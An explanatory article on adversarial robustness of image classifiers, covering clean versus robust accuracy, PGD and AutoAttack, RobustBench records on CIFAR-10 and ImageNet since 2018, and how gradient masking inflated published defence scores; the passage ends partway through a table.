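# Robust accuracy and clean accuracy on image benchmarks: why resistance to adversarial examples has lagged ordinary accuracy

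## What do clean accuracy and robust accuracy measure?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "horse" or "truck", to a picture. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called parameters, until they label the pictures correctly. The usual measure of a classifier is its clean accuracy, or standard accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is a harsher measure. It is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has searched for a change to each image, within a fixed size limit, that would cause a wrong label.

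Research on robust accuracy grew out of a finding that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They could make a network mislabel a photograph with a change that people could hardly see, and they named such images adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the term this way, defining an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made from a real one by a small, deliberate change intended to get a wrong output from the network.

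A classifier can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by robust accuracy. The tables that Croce and colleagues publish with the leaderboard's software include, for comparison, one ordinary network trained with no defence, which has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

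### The test images

Most of the numbers in this field come from two collections of images, the smaller of which is CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000, which contain exactly 1,000 images of each class. The classes do not overlap, and neither automobiles nor trucks include pickup trucks. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, all whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a network receives an image as 3,072 numbers.

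ImageNet is much larger and harder. For the version that became a standard benchmark, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and people labelled each one by hand with one of 1,000 categories (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). No category contains another, so "dog" and "terrier" could not both be on the list. According to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the 2012 edition has 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers held back the test labels, so researchers commonly report results on the validation images. The contest's main score accepted the right label among a classifier's five best guesses, but clean accuracy on ImageNet now usually counts only the top guess.

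On either dataset, clean accuracy is the fraction of test images that the classifier labels correctly. Because the test images come from the same source as the training images, it estimates how often the classifier would be right on a new image of the same kind. It does not measure accuracy on images that lie very close to the test images but that no camera would have produced.

Testing on images with random noise does not measure resistance to adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on small networks that read handwritten digits. The networks still labelled 51% of the digits correctly under random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, but none under adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large.

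### What the attacker may change

A robust accuracy figure can be interpreted only with its threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the classifier. RobustBench assumes the attacker has the whole network, including its parameters. This is called the white-box setting, and it is the most dangerous case. RobustBench uses two rules for the size of the change, each with its own perturbation limit, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon).

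Let $\delta$ be the list of changes that the attacker makes to an image, one number for each colour value. The l-infinity rule caps the largest single change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

The l-2 rule caps the overall length of the change, in the sense of ordinary geometry:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \epsilon$$

For CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 8/255 under the l-infinity rule and at 0.5 under the l-2 rule. For ImageNet, the l-infinity limit is 4/255. The limits are fractions of 255 because software divides each colour value by 255 to put it between 0 and 1, so 8/255 means 8 steps on the original scale. A value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128 under the CIFAR-10 limit, and from 116 to 124 under the ImageNet limit. These changes are at most about 3% and 1.6% of the full range, but the attacker may change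 every value in the image at once and choose the direction separately for each.

Under the l-2 rule, an attacker could use the whole allowance of 0.5 to move a single colour value by 127 steps, or spread it evenly over all 3,072 values and move each by a little over 2. An image in which every value has moved by the full 8 steps that the l-infinity rule allows has an l-2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l-2 limit. Scores under the two rules are therefore not comparable. Most work uses the l-infinity rule, and a CIFAR-10 score quoted without further detail normally refers to l-infinity at 8/255.

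Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used simple arithmetic to explain how such small changes can do harm. Suppose that part of a classifier multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$, up or down to match the sign of its weight, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights and $n$ is the number of values. With $\epsilon$ at 8/255 and an average weight of 0.1, changing one value raises the total by about 0.003, and changing all 3,072 raises it by about 9.6. Random noise has no such effect, because the increases and decreases it causes tend to cancel. Real networks are more complicated than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train.

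### How an attack searches: PGD

To find a harmful change, the attacker measures how wrong the classifier is using the training loss, a number that is small when the classifier gives high probability to the right label and large when it does not. The attacker then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether raising each colour value would increase or decrease the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an attack that changes every colour value by the full limit in a single step, in the direction that increases the loss.

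Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the update like this:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ is the attacked image after $t$ steps, and $y$ is the correct label. $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, which the attack leaves alone. $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only its sign, plus or minus, for each colour value. $\alpha$ is the step size. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the threat model permits, and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection, which moves any value that has strayed outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge of it. (The name says "descent" although the attack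 climbs: it descends on the negative of the loss.)

If a colour value is 120 in the original image and the limit is 8, the attack can change it to anything from 112 to 128. Suppose the step size is 2 and earlier steps have brought the value to 127. If the gradient there is positive, a higher value would raise the loss, so the step adds 2 to give 129, and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient were negative, the step would give 125 and the projection would change nothing. The attack updates all 3,072 values at once, then computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats. Attackers usually start from a random point within the permitted range.

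Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. How well a PGD score measures robustness depends on this conjecture, which holds less well for some defended networks than for the ones they tested.

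### Training against the attack: the min-max objective

The same paper turned the attack into a training method. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make it small on the most harmful permitted version of each one:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, x_k+\delta, y_k)$$

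In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the permitted change $\delta$ that most raises the loss on the $k$-th training image, $x_k$, with label $y_k$. The sum, divided by $N$, averages these worst-case losses over all $N$ training images. (Mądry and colleagues average over the whole source of the data, of which the training set is a sample.) In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses $\theta$ to make this average as small as possible. Without the inner maximum, the expression describes ordinary training.

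Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD is used to approximate the solution. The trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each, and updates the parameters on the attacked versions with their original labels. The next batch needs new attacks because the parameters have changed. Danskin's theorem justifies updating on the attacked images as though they were ordinary data. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, because the network's loss is not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. They relied instead on observing that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

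For CIFAR-10 they used a limit of 8, with 7 steps of size 2. The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design trained normally, and it labelled 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. Later record-setting methods build on this objective.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

By 2020, researchers were measuring robust accuracy with attacks they chose and tuned themselves, and a weak or badly tuned attack makes a network look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack as a fixed replacement that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in a set order, each only on the images the network still classifies correctly.

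It begins with APGD-CE, a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. The steps start at twice the perturbation limit. At fixed checkpoints, the attack counts how many recent steps raised the loss. If fewer than three-quarters did, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far. "CE" stands for cross-entropy, the usual training loss. When a network is extremely confident, the probability of the right label rounds to exactly 1 in computer arithmetic and the gradient comes out as exactly 0, which gives the attack no direction to follow. Multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its predicted labels. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient information that attacks use, so the network looks robust when it isn't.

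Next comes targeted APGD-DLR, which makes the same kind of search with a loss that scaling cannot affect. In its basic form, the difference of logits ratio is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_y$ is the output score (logit) of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5, the runner-up 3 and the third class 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiply every score by 100 and it is still −0.5. It turns positive only when a wrong class takes the lead. AutoAttack uses a variant that pushes the image towards one particular wrong class at a time and tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

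The third attack, targeted FAB, instead looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and succeeds if that change fits within the limit. The last, Square Attack, makes random changes and checks only the network's output scores, up to 5,000 times per image. Because it uses no gradients, it is useful against networks whose gradients are misleading.

An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly to begin with and all four attacks then fail. The attacks overlap a great deal, though not entirely. Croce and Hein ran each of them separately on a network from Mądry and colleagues and recorded these accuracies:

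| Attack | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 44.75 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 44.28 |
| Targeted FAB | 44.75 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 |
| All four together | 44.04 |

The combined figure is lower than any single one because the network classified 24 of the 10,000 images correctly under the strongest attack but misclassified them under another. Averaging the four figures would have given 46.72%, which overstates the network's robustness because Square Attack is weak.

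### Which models RobustBench admits

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, and Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier for which they do not trust it. The first kind generally has zero gradients with respect to the image. Some defences, for example, round the input to a few coarse levels, so a small change usually has no effect on the output. Attacks that follow gradients then fail even where adversarial examples are plentiful. The second kind makes random choices while it runs, so the same image can receive different labels on different runs. This makes the gradients noisy and the definition of robust accuracy unclear. The third kind solves an optimisation problem for each image before answering, and computing a gradient through that process is very difficult or takes an extremely large amount of computation.

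In each case, their reason is that such defences often make attacks harder to run without making the labels much more stable, and that no standard test works reliably across them, so each would need an attack built by hand. Croce and colleagues concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and promise to relax them if a dependable test appears. Because the rules leave some room for error, AutoAttack also prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so if it succeeds where those attacks failed, the gradients are probably misleading.

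### Reading a score

The highest CIFAR-10 robust accuracy in the software's tables is 73.71%, from a network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Its clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it mislabels 632 of the 10,000 test images with no attacker present. AutoAttack finds changes that make it mislabel another 1,997. It still labels the remaining 7,371 correctly, which gives the 73.71%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

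The score is a worst case for each image and an average over images. A single successful change is enough to fail an image, however many millions of other changes leave its label intact. But one fragile image costs the classifier only a hundredth of a point. (RobustBench evaluates ImageNet models on 5,000 images, where each is worth a fiftieth.)

Robust accuracy is properly defined as the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. The measured figure is only an upper bound on the true one, because nobody can try every change. Even if the attacker could use only whole steps on the 0 to 255 scale, a mid-toned CIFAR-10 image would have 17 options for each of its 3,072 values, and the number of combinations has 3,780 digits. Computing the exact answer is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method can do it efficiently in general, even for networks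 with a single layer. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the image is safe, because a better search might have succeeded.

The first results from Mądry and colleagues show this effect. A single CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Other methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no permitted change to a given image can alter the label the network assigns it. These certified figures are often much too low, particularly for networks that were not trained for certification, so RobustBench leaves them out.

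For most admitted models, the upper bound seems close to the true robust accuracy. The developers of the model that led the CIFAR-10 table in 2021 added another attack to AutoAttack, which lowered the model's score only from 66.58% to 66.56%. In such cases the leaderboard shows the lower number, and Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. But the gap can be large. For the one model that had triggered the warning by then, running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one cut the score from 18.50% to 7.40%.

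## How far has each kind of accuracy risen since 2018?

On the two main benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, robust accuracy has risen more than clean accuracy in recent years. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 73.71% in 2024, and on ImageNet it doubled from 29.22% in 2019 to 59.68% in 2023. The best clean accuracy stopped rising at 99.50% on CIFAR-10 in 2020 and at 91.00% on ImageNet in 2022. Robust accuracy still trails by about 26 points on CIFAR-10 and 31 on ImageNet, and whether the gap has shrunk throughout the period depends on how it is measured.

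### The CIFAR-10 record

In April 2026 RobustBench ranked 98 defended networks on CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity rule at 8/255 and listed the venue and year of each publication. AutoAttack dates from 2020, so networks from 2018 and 2019 were scored later, and their scores can differ from those their developers originally reported. Where a stronger attack has since lowered a score, the series below uses the lower figure.

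The matching series for clean accuracy comes from a paper on what robustness costs in ordinary accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took clean accuracies from Papers with Code, a website that ranks published results, and gives for each year the highest figure that anyone had published by then. Side by side, the main steps look like this:

| Published | Record robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy of the same network (%) | Best clean accuracy of any network by then (%) | Gap between the two records (points) |
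|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04 | 87.14 | at least 96.0 | at least 51.96 |
| Mid-2019 | 53.08 | 84.92 | 99.37 | 46.29 |
| Mid-2019 | 54.92 | 87.11 | 99.37 | 44.45 |
| Late 2019 | 59.53 | 89.69 | 99.37 | 39.84 |
| October 2020 | 65.87 | 91.10 | 99.50 | 33.63 |
| March 2021 | 66.56 | 92.23 | 99.50 | 32.94 |
| Mid-2023 | 70.69 | 93.25 | 99.50 | 28.81 |
| Late 2023 | 71.07 | 93.27 | 99.50 | 28.43 |
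| 2024 | 73.71 | 93.68 | 99.50 | 25.79 |

The 2018 network is from Mądry and colleagues, and the 2024 network is from Bartoldson and colleagues. The limit for the 53.08% network was slightly smaller, about 7.9/255.

The two records in each row belong to different networks. The highest clean accuracies come from networks with no defence, and the undefended comparison networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both have a robust accuracy of zero. No single network comes close to both 99.50% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

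Bunzel gives 93.57% as the best clean accuracy of 2018, which must be too low. The same paper lists a 2016 WideResNet at 96.0%, and Mądry and colleagues had trained an ordinary network to 95.2% by 2017. The error probably comes from Bunzel's data source, the Papers with Code rankings. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, has trimmed them, and Bunzel warns that only 20 to 22 entries remain for each CIFAR dataset, so one missing paper can change a yearly best. The true figure for 2018 must lie between 96.0% and 99.37%, the best of 2019. The table uses 96.0%, so it shows the smallest possible gap between clean and robust accuracy for 2018.

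Record robust accuracy rose 29.67 points in six years, and more than half of that rise, 15.49 points, had come by the end of 2019. The record rose another 6.34 points in 2020, only 0.69 in 2021 and 2022 combined, 4.51 in 2023 and 2.64 in 2024.

### Records that did not last

A higher CIFAR-10 figure, 75.28%, is still cited, and Bunzel gave it as the top score in July 2026. It belongs to MeanSparse, a June 2024 method that adds an operation to a trained network. The operation interferes with the gradients that an attack needs. When the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation while computing gradients, a technique known as BPDA, AutoAttack's version of PGD lowers the score to 73.10%. MeanSparse was applied to the 73.71% network from Bartoldson and colleagues, so on the corrected figures it did not make that network more robust.

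Corrections also lowered MeanSparse's other record scores under AutoAttack, from 62.12% to 58.92% on ImageNet, from 44.78% to 42.25% on CIFAR-100, and from 87.28% to 84.33% on CIFAR-10 under the l-2 rule. None of them is in first place any more.

An earlier case would have distorted the dated series even more. A network from late 2021 scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have stood as the record until 2024. Its score falls to 64.20% when the attacker also tries adversarial examples made for the network its developers built it from. Accepting the higher score would have dated most of the progress of 2023 two years too early.

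### ImageNet

The robust accuracy figures for ImageNet, where the limit is 4/255, come from a February 2026 copy of the tables included with the leaderboard's software. The copy is held by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The oldest defended ImageNet network in the tables dates from 2019, so the comparison starts a year later than on CIFAR-10. The clean records again come from Bunzel.

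| Published | Record robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy of the same network (%) | Best clean accuracy of any network by then (%) | Gap between the two records (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 29.22 | 62.56 | 87.54 | 58.32 |
| 2020 | 38.14 | 68.46 | 90.20 | 52.06 |
| September 2022 | 47.60 | 73.76 | 91.00 | 43.40 |
| February 2023 | 59.56 | 78.92 | 91.00 | 31.44 |
| December 2023 | 59.68 | 78.62 | 91.00 | 31.32 |

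The largest increase, almost 12 points, came between September 2022 and February 2023. The top two networks are effectively tied, since the 0.12-point difference between them is six images out of 5,000.

The leaderboard understates what researchers have achieved on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) introduced AdvXL, which reduces the compute needed for adversarial training enough to use it on very large networks and datasets. Its largest network, a vision transformer trained on the billion-image DataComp-1B collection, beat the earlier l-infinity record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points, reaching about 71%. That is well above the 62.12% that MeanSparse scored before its correction. The February 2026 table does not include the AdvXL network, so its score has not had the outside checks that lowered the MeanSparse figures. If the score holds up, the gap between clean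 and robust accuracy on ImageNet is about 20 points, not 31.

The gap on ImageNet also depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The 91.00% comes from CoCa, a very large model from 2022 that few networks in use come near. The median clean accuracy in the ranking that Bunzel used is 82.60%, and the leaderboard's best robust network trails that median by about 23 points. The choice hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where the median is already 98.90%.

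### CIFAR-100 and the l-2 rule

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but are sorted into 100 classes, and robust accuracy on them is much lower. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, RobustBench lists robust accuracy of 28.42% for the best network of 2019, 36.88% for October 2020 and 42.66% for the current leader, which dates from 2023. The best clean accuracy is 96.08%, so the gap is still more than 53 points. That is wider than the CIFAR-10 gap in 2018, if the clean record on CIFAR-10 that year was near 96%.

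CIFAR-10 networks do better under the l-2 rule, with its limit of 0.5. The record rose from 69.24% in 2019 to 80.53% in October 2020, 82.32% in March 2021 and 84.97% in 2023. The 2023 figure is 14.53 points below the clean record. As on the l-infinity track, most of the gain came early, with 11.29 points in the first year or so and 4.44 after that.

### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench has largely stopped recording new work. Sorted by the year of publication, the 98 defended networks on the April 2026 CIFAR-10 table break down as follows:

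| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 1 | 18 | 25 | 23 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

The newest entry on the ImageNet table is from September 2024. Bunzel counted 186 networks on four tracks in July 2026 and also found none later than 2024. The top of the table has changed slowly. An earlier copy of the RobustBench page shows that in late 2020 the 65.87% network ranked first, more than five points ahead of the best network from any other paper. Five and a half years later it still ranked thirteenth.

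Work continued in 2025, though the row for that year is empty. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 AAAI paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports a CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 74.97% under AutoAttack and a clean accuracy of 95.76%, both higher than those of the leaderboard's top network. It also reports 44.07% on CIFAR-100 and 86.06% under the l-2 rule, again above the leaders. The paper claims an improvement of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10, but it measures from the 2023 record of 71.07%. Compared with the 73.71% reached in 2024, the gain is 1.26 points.

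These scores come from the developers' own runs of AutoAttack. The networks are standard vision transformers trained with a known form of adversarial training, and they lack the kind of added component that made AutoAttack overestimate robustness in MeanSparse, so there is less reason to expect a large correction. Still, the 74.97% record is provisional, unlike the 73.71% one.

### Three ways to measure the gap

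The gap between the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy has narrowed on both benchmarks. On CIFAR-10 it halved, from at least 52 percentage points in 2018 to 25.79 in 2024, or to 24.53 with the network from Wu and colleagues. On ImageNet it fell from 58.32 points to 31.32 on the leaderboard's figures. The accuracy that the record robust network itself loses under attack has also fallen, from 43.10 points in 2018 to 19.97 in 2024 on CIFAR-10, and from 33.34 in 2019 to 18.94 in 2023 on ImageNet.

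Comparing gains in percentage points favors whichever accuracy starts lower, because a network at 96% has only four points left to gain. Going from 96% to 97% removes a quarter of all mistakes, whereas going from 44% to 45% removes one in 56. The factor by which each error rate fell allows for this difference. Robust error, the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong under attack, fell on CIFAR-10 from 55.96% in 2018 to 26.29% in 2024, a factor of 2.1. (The withdrawn robust accuracy of 75.28% would have made it 2.3.) Clean error fell from the 4.0% of the 2016 WideResNet to 0.50%, a factor of 8. By this measure, clean accuracy improved much more, and the gap widened.

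That comparison starts counting clean accuracy two years earlier than robust accuracy, though, and the result depends heavily on this. If both counts start in 2019, robust accuracy comes out ahead, since robust error fell from 40.47% to 26.29%, a factor of 1.5, while clean error fell from 0.63% to 0.50%, a factor of 1.3. If both start in 2018, the result depends on the clean record for that year, which is missing. Clean error has since fallen 8-fold if that record was 96.0%, but only 1.3-fold if it was as high as 99.37%. The two errors would have fallen by the same factor if the record had been about 98.9%.

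Dividing each year's robust error by its clean error gives the number of mistakes the best robust classifier makes under attack for every mistake the best ordinary classifier makes on unaltered images. The yearly ratios show when the gap stopped widening by this measure.

| Year | CIFAR-10 clean error (%) | CIFAR-10 robust error (%) | Ratio | ImageNet clean error (%) | ImageNet robust error (%) | Ratio |
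|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.63 | 40.47 | 64 | 12.46 | 70.78 | 5.7 |
| 2020 | 0.50 | 34.13 | 68 | 9.80 | 61.86 | 6.3 |
| 2021 | 0.50 | 33.44 | 67 | 9.80 | 61.86 | 6.3 |
| 2022 | 0.50 | 33.44 | 67 | 9.00 | 52.40 | 5.8 |
| 2023 | 0.50 | 28.93 | 58 | 9.00 | 40.32 | 4.5 |
| 2024 | 0.50 | 26.29 | 53 | 9.00 | 40.32 | 4.5 |

If we use the 2016 WideResNet's accuracy as the clean record for 2018, the CIFAR-10 ratio for that year would be 14. The ratio may therefore have risen nearly fivefold by 2020, but if the true 2018 record was higher, the ratio rose less or even fell. Since 2020 it has fallen on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The AdvXL network would bring the ImageNet ratio down to about 3.2.

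The CIFAR-10 ratios depend on very few images. A clean error of 0.50% is 50 of the 10,000 test images, while the best robust network on the leaderboard misclassifies 2,629 under attack. If a new network got 25 of those 50 right, the ratio would double without any change in robustness. The ImageNet ratios are steadier, since a 9% error is 4,500 of the 50,000 validation images.

The remaining measure is speed, in points gained per year. From 2018 to 2024, the robust record on CIFAR-10 rose by an average of 4.9 points a year, and the clean record by at most 0.6. The robust record's gains slowed sharply, from 10.9 points a year up to 2020 to 2.0 a year from then until 2024, while the clean record gained nothing after 2020. On ImageNet, the robust record rose by 5.4 points a year from 2020 to 2024, and the clean record by 0.2. Robust accuracy has risen faster throughout, but this measure has the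 same bias as the gap in points, since clean accuracy had so little left to gain.

The gap between clean and robust accuracy narrowed over the whole period when measured in percentage points or by speed of improvement. When measured by error rates, it widened at first, if the clean record of 2018 was well below 98.9%, and has narrowed since 2020. It has not widened on either benchmark since 2020 by any measure.

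### Did robust accuracy stall while clean accuracy kept rising?

The claim about clean accuracy holds only for the early years. On CIFAR-10, the clean record rose by 0.13 points, or 13 test images, between 2019 and 2020 and has stayed at 99.50% since. On ImageNet, it rose by 2.66 points in 2020 and by another 0.80 in 2022. Both records are so close to the maximum that these test sets can no longer measure much improvement in ordinary image recognition.

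The claim about robust accuracy is wrong for the overall records. Since 2020, the robust accuracy record has risen by 7.84 points on CIFAR-10 and 21.54 points on ImageNet, even without counting networks that nobody submitted to the leaderboard. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues described clean accuracy of about 100% and robust accuracy barely above 70%. Robust accuracy had climbed slowly to that level from a very low start.

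The one real pause in robust accuracy was on CIFAR-10, where the record rose only from 65.87% to 66.56% between October 2020 and early 2023. Over much the same period, the ImageNet record rose from 38.14% to 47.60%. The CIFAR-10 record then rose by 4.51 points in 2023.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has barely risen since 2020 among networks trained only on the dataset's own 50,000 training images. Every overall record since late 2019 belongs to a network that was also trained on other real photographs or synthetic data. Among networks for which RobustBench notes no such additions, the best robust accuracy was 57.14% in October 2020 and 58.09% in April 2026. The 2026 figure comes from a network published in 2024.

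## Can the published robust accuracy figures be trusted?

Developers usually test their own defences, and before 2020 the robust accuracies they published were often far too high. Three CIFAR-10 defences from 2019, which their developers scored between 60% and 69%, proved less robust than the 2018 network from Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack scores are much more reliable. They seem accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point for conventional adversarially trained networks, but can be wrong by tens of points for unusual defences.

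### How gradient masking defeats an attack

Gradient masking leaves PGD and similar attacks without a usable direction in which to change the image, so they fail and the tester counts the image as safe. Harmful changes still exist within the permitted limit, and an attacker can find them with a different search method.

The formula for the gradient of the usual training loss shows why an extremely confident network has this effect. If $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$, $z_i$ is the score behind that probability, and $y$ is the correct class, then

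$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

Every term contains $p_i$, the probability of a wrong class, which shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. If the correct class leads its only serious rival by 10 points of score, the rival's probability is about 0.00005, which is small but usable. Multiplying every score by 20 changes none of the network's answers, but it raises the lead to 200 and reduces the rival's probability to about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero.

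Croce and Hein found that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss was zero for almost every colour value in a CIFAR-10 network published in 2019. AutoAttack's first attack, which uses this loss, lowered the network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, but the full set of four attacks lowered it to 40.22%. The gap was larger for a network that Pang and colleagues published in 2020. The first attack left it with 89.48% accuracy, about 16 points above the best result on the leaderboard today, while an attack whose loss does not depend on the scale of the network's scores left it with 0.00%.

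### Defences that fell to stronger attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design inevitably masks gradients. They described three causes: operations such as rounding that have no usable gradient, randomness that changes the gradient between runs, and very long computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. The kinds of classifier that RobustBench excludes closely match these causes.

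They tested nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which argued for robustness against an attacker who knows the whole network but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks reduced six of these to accuracies between 0% and 9%, and partly overcame the seventh, which they tested on handwritten digits and which kept 55%. (Some of the papers had proposed adding adversarial training, and these figures are for the defence without it.)

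The other two papers used adversarial training. The network from one kept 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about half the usual perturbation limit. The network from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% at almost exactly the usual limit, in line with its developers' claims.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of gradient masking:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- An attack that sees only the network's outputs does better than one that uses its gradients.
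- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds harmful changes that a gradient attack misses.
- Raising the perturbation limit does not make the attack succeed more often.

They cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat any defence that showed none of the signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is a mistake, particularly for defences that inject random noise, because some networks with masked gradients pass all five checks.

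A better safeguard is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for one particular defence after studying how it works. Almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences chosen from three leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen substantially below the claimed figures, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks.

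The thirteen defences were not a random sample, since each had to illustrate a distinct idea, so the result does not mean that every defence of the period would fail. But Tramèr and colleagues chose them before attacking them and reported every result. In all but one case the developers accepted that the attacks worked. The new attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques. Developers had often taken an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adjusting it to their own.

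### What AutoAttack corrected

AutoAttack made it possible to test many defences in the same way. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks from recent papers and compared the results with the published figures. It gave a lower robust accuracy for all but one, which differed by 0.03 percentage points. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. They also tested nine randomised defences with an adapted version. All nine scored lower than their developers had reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

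In their main comparison of 28 networks on CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity rule, the published robust accuracy was at most 5.74 percentage points too high for 18 networks and between 11.52 and 39.97 points too high for the other 10. The smaller errors mostly came from reasonable tests that were slightly too weak, whereas most of the robustness reported for the other 10 networks did not exist.

Clean accuracy would have been a useful clue to which figures were unreliable. Eight of the ten networks with large corrections had a clean accuracy above 89%, compared with one of the other eighteen. When a network seemed to gain a lot of robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy, its developers had usually tested it badly.

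Adversarial training did not guarantee a reliable figure either. The three networks at the start of this section all used some form of it, and their scores fell from 68.7% to 36.45%, from 66.9% to 26.93%, and from 60.6% to 36.64%. A possible reason, according to Tramèr and colleagues, is that if the attack used in training often fails to find harmful changes, the network does not learn to resist an attack that finds them.

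The most dramatic corrections are at the bottom of the leaderboard. In a copy of the RobustBench table from late 2020, the last place belongs to the ordinary network with no defence, and these four defences are directly above it:

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy its developers reported (%) | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold regularization | 90.84 | 40 | 1.35 |
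| Hidden-space restriction | 89.16 | 32.32 | 0.28 |
| Jacobian regularization (JARN) | 93.79 | 15.5 | 0.26 |
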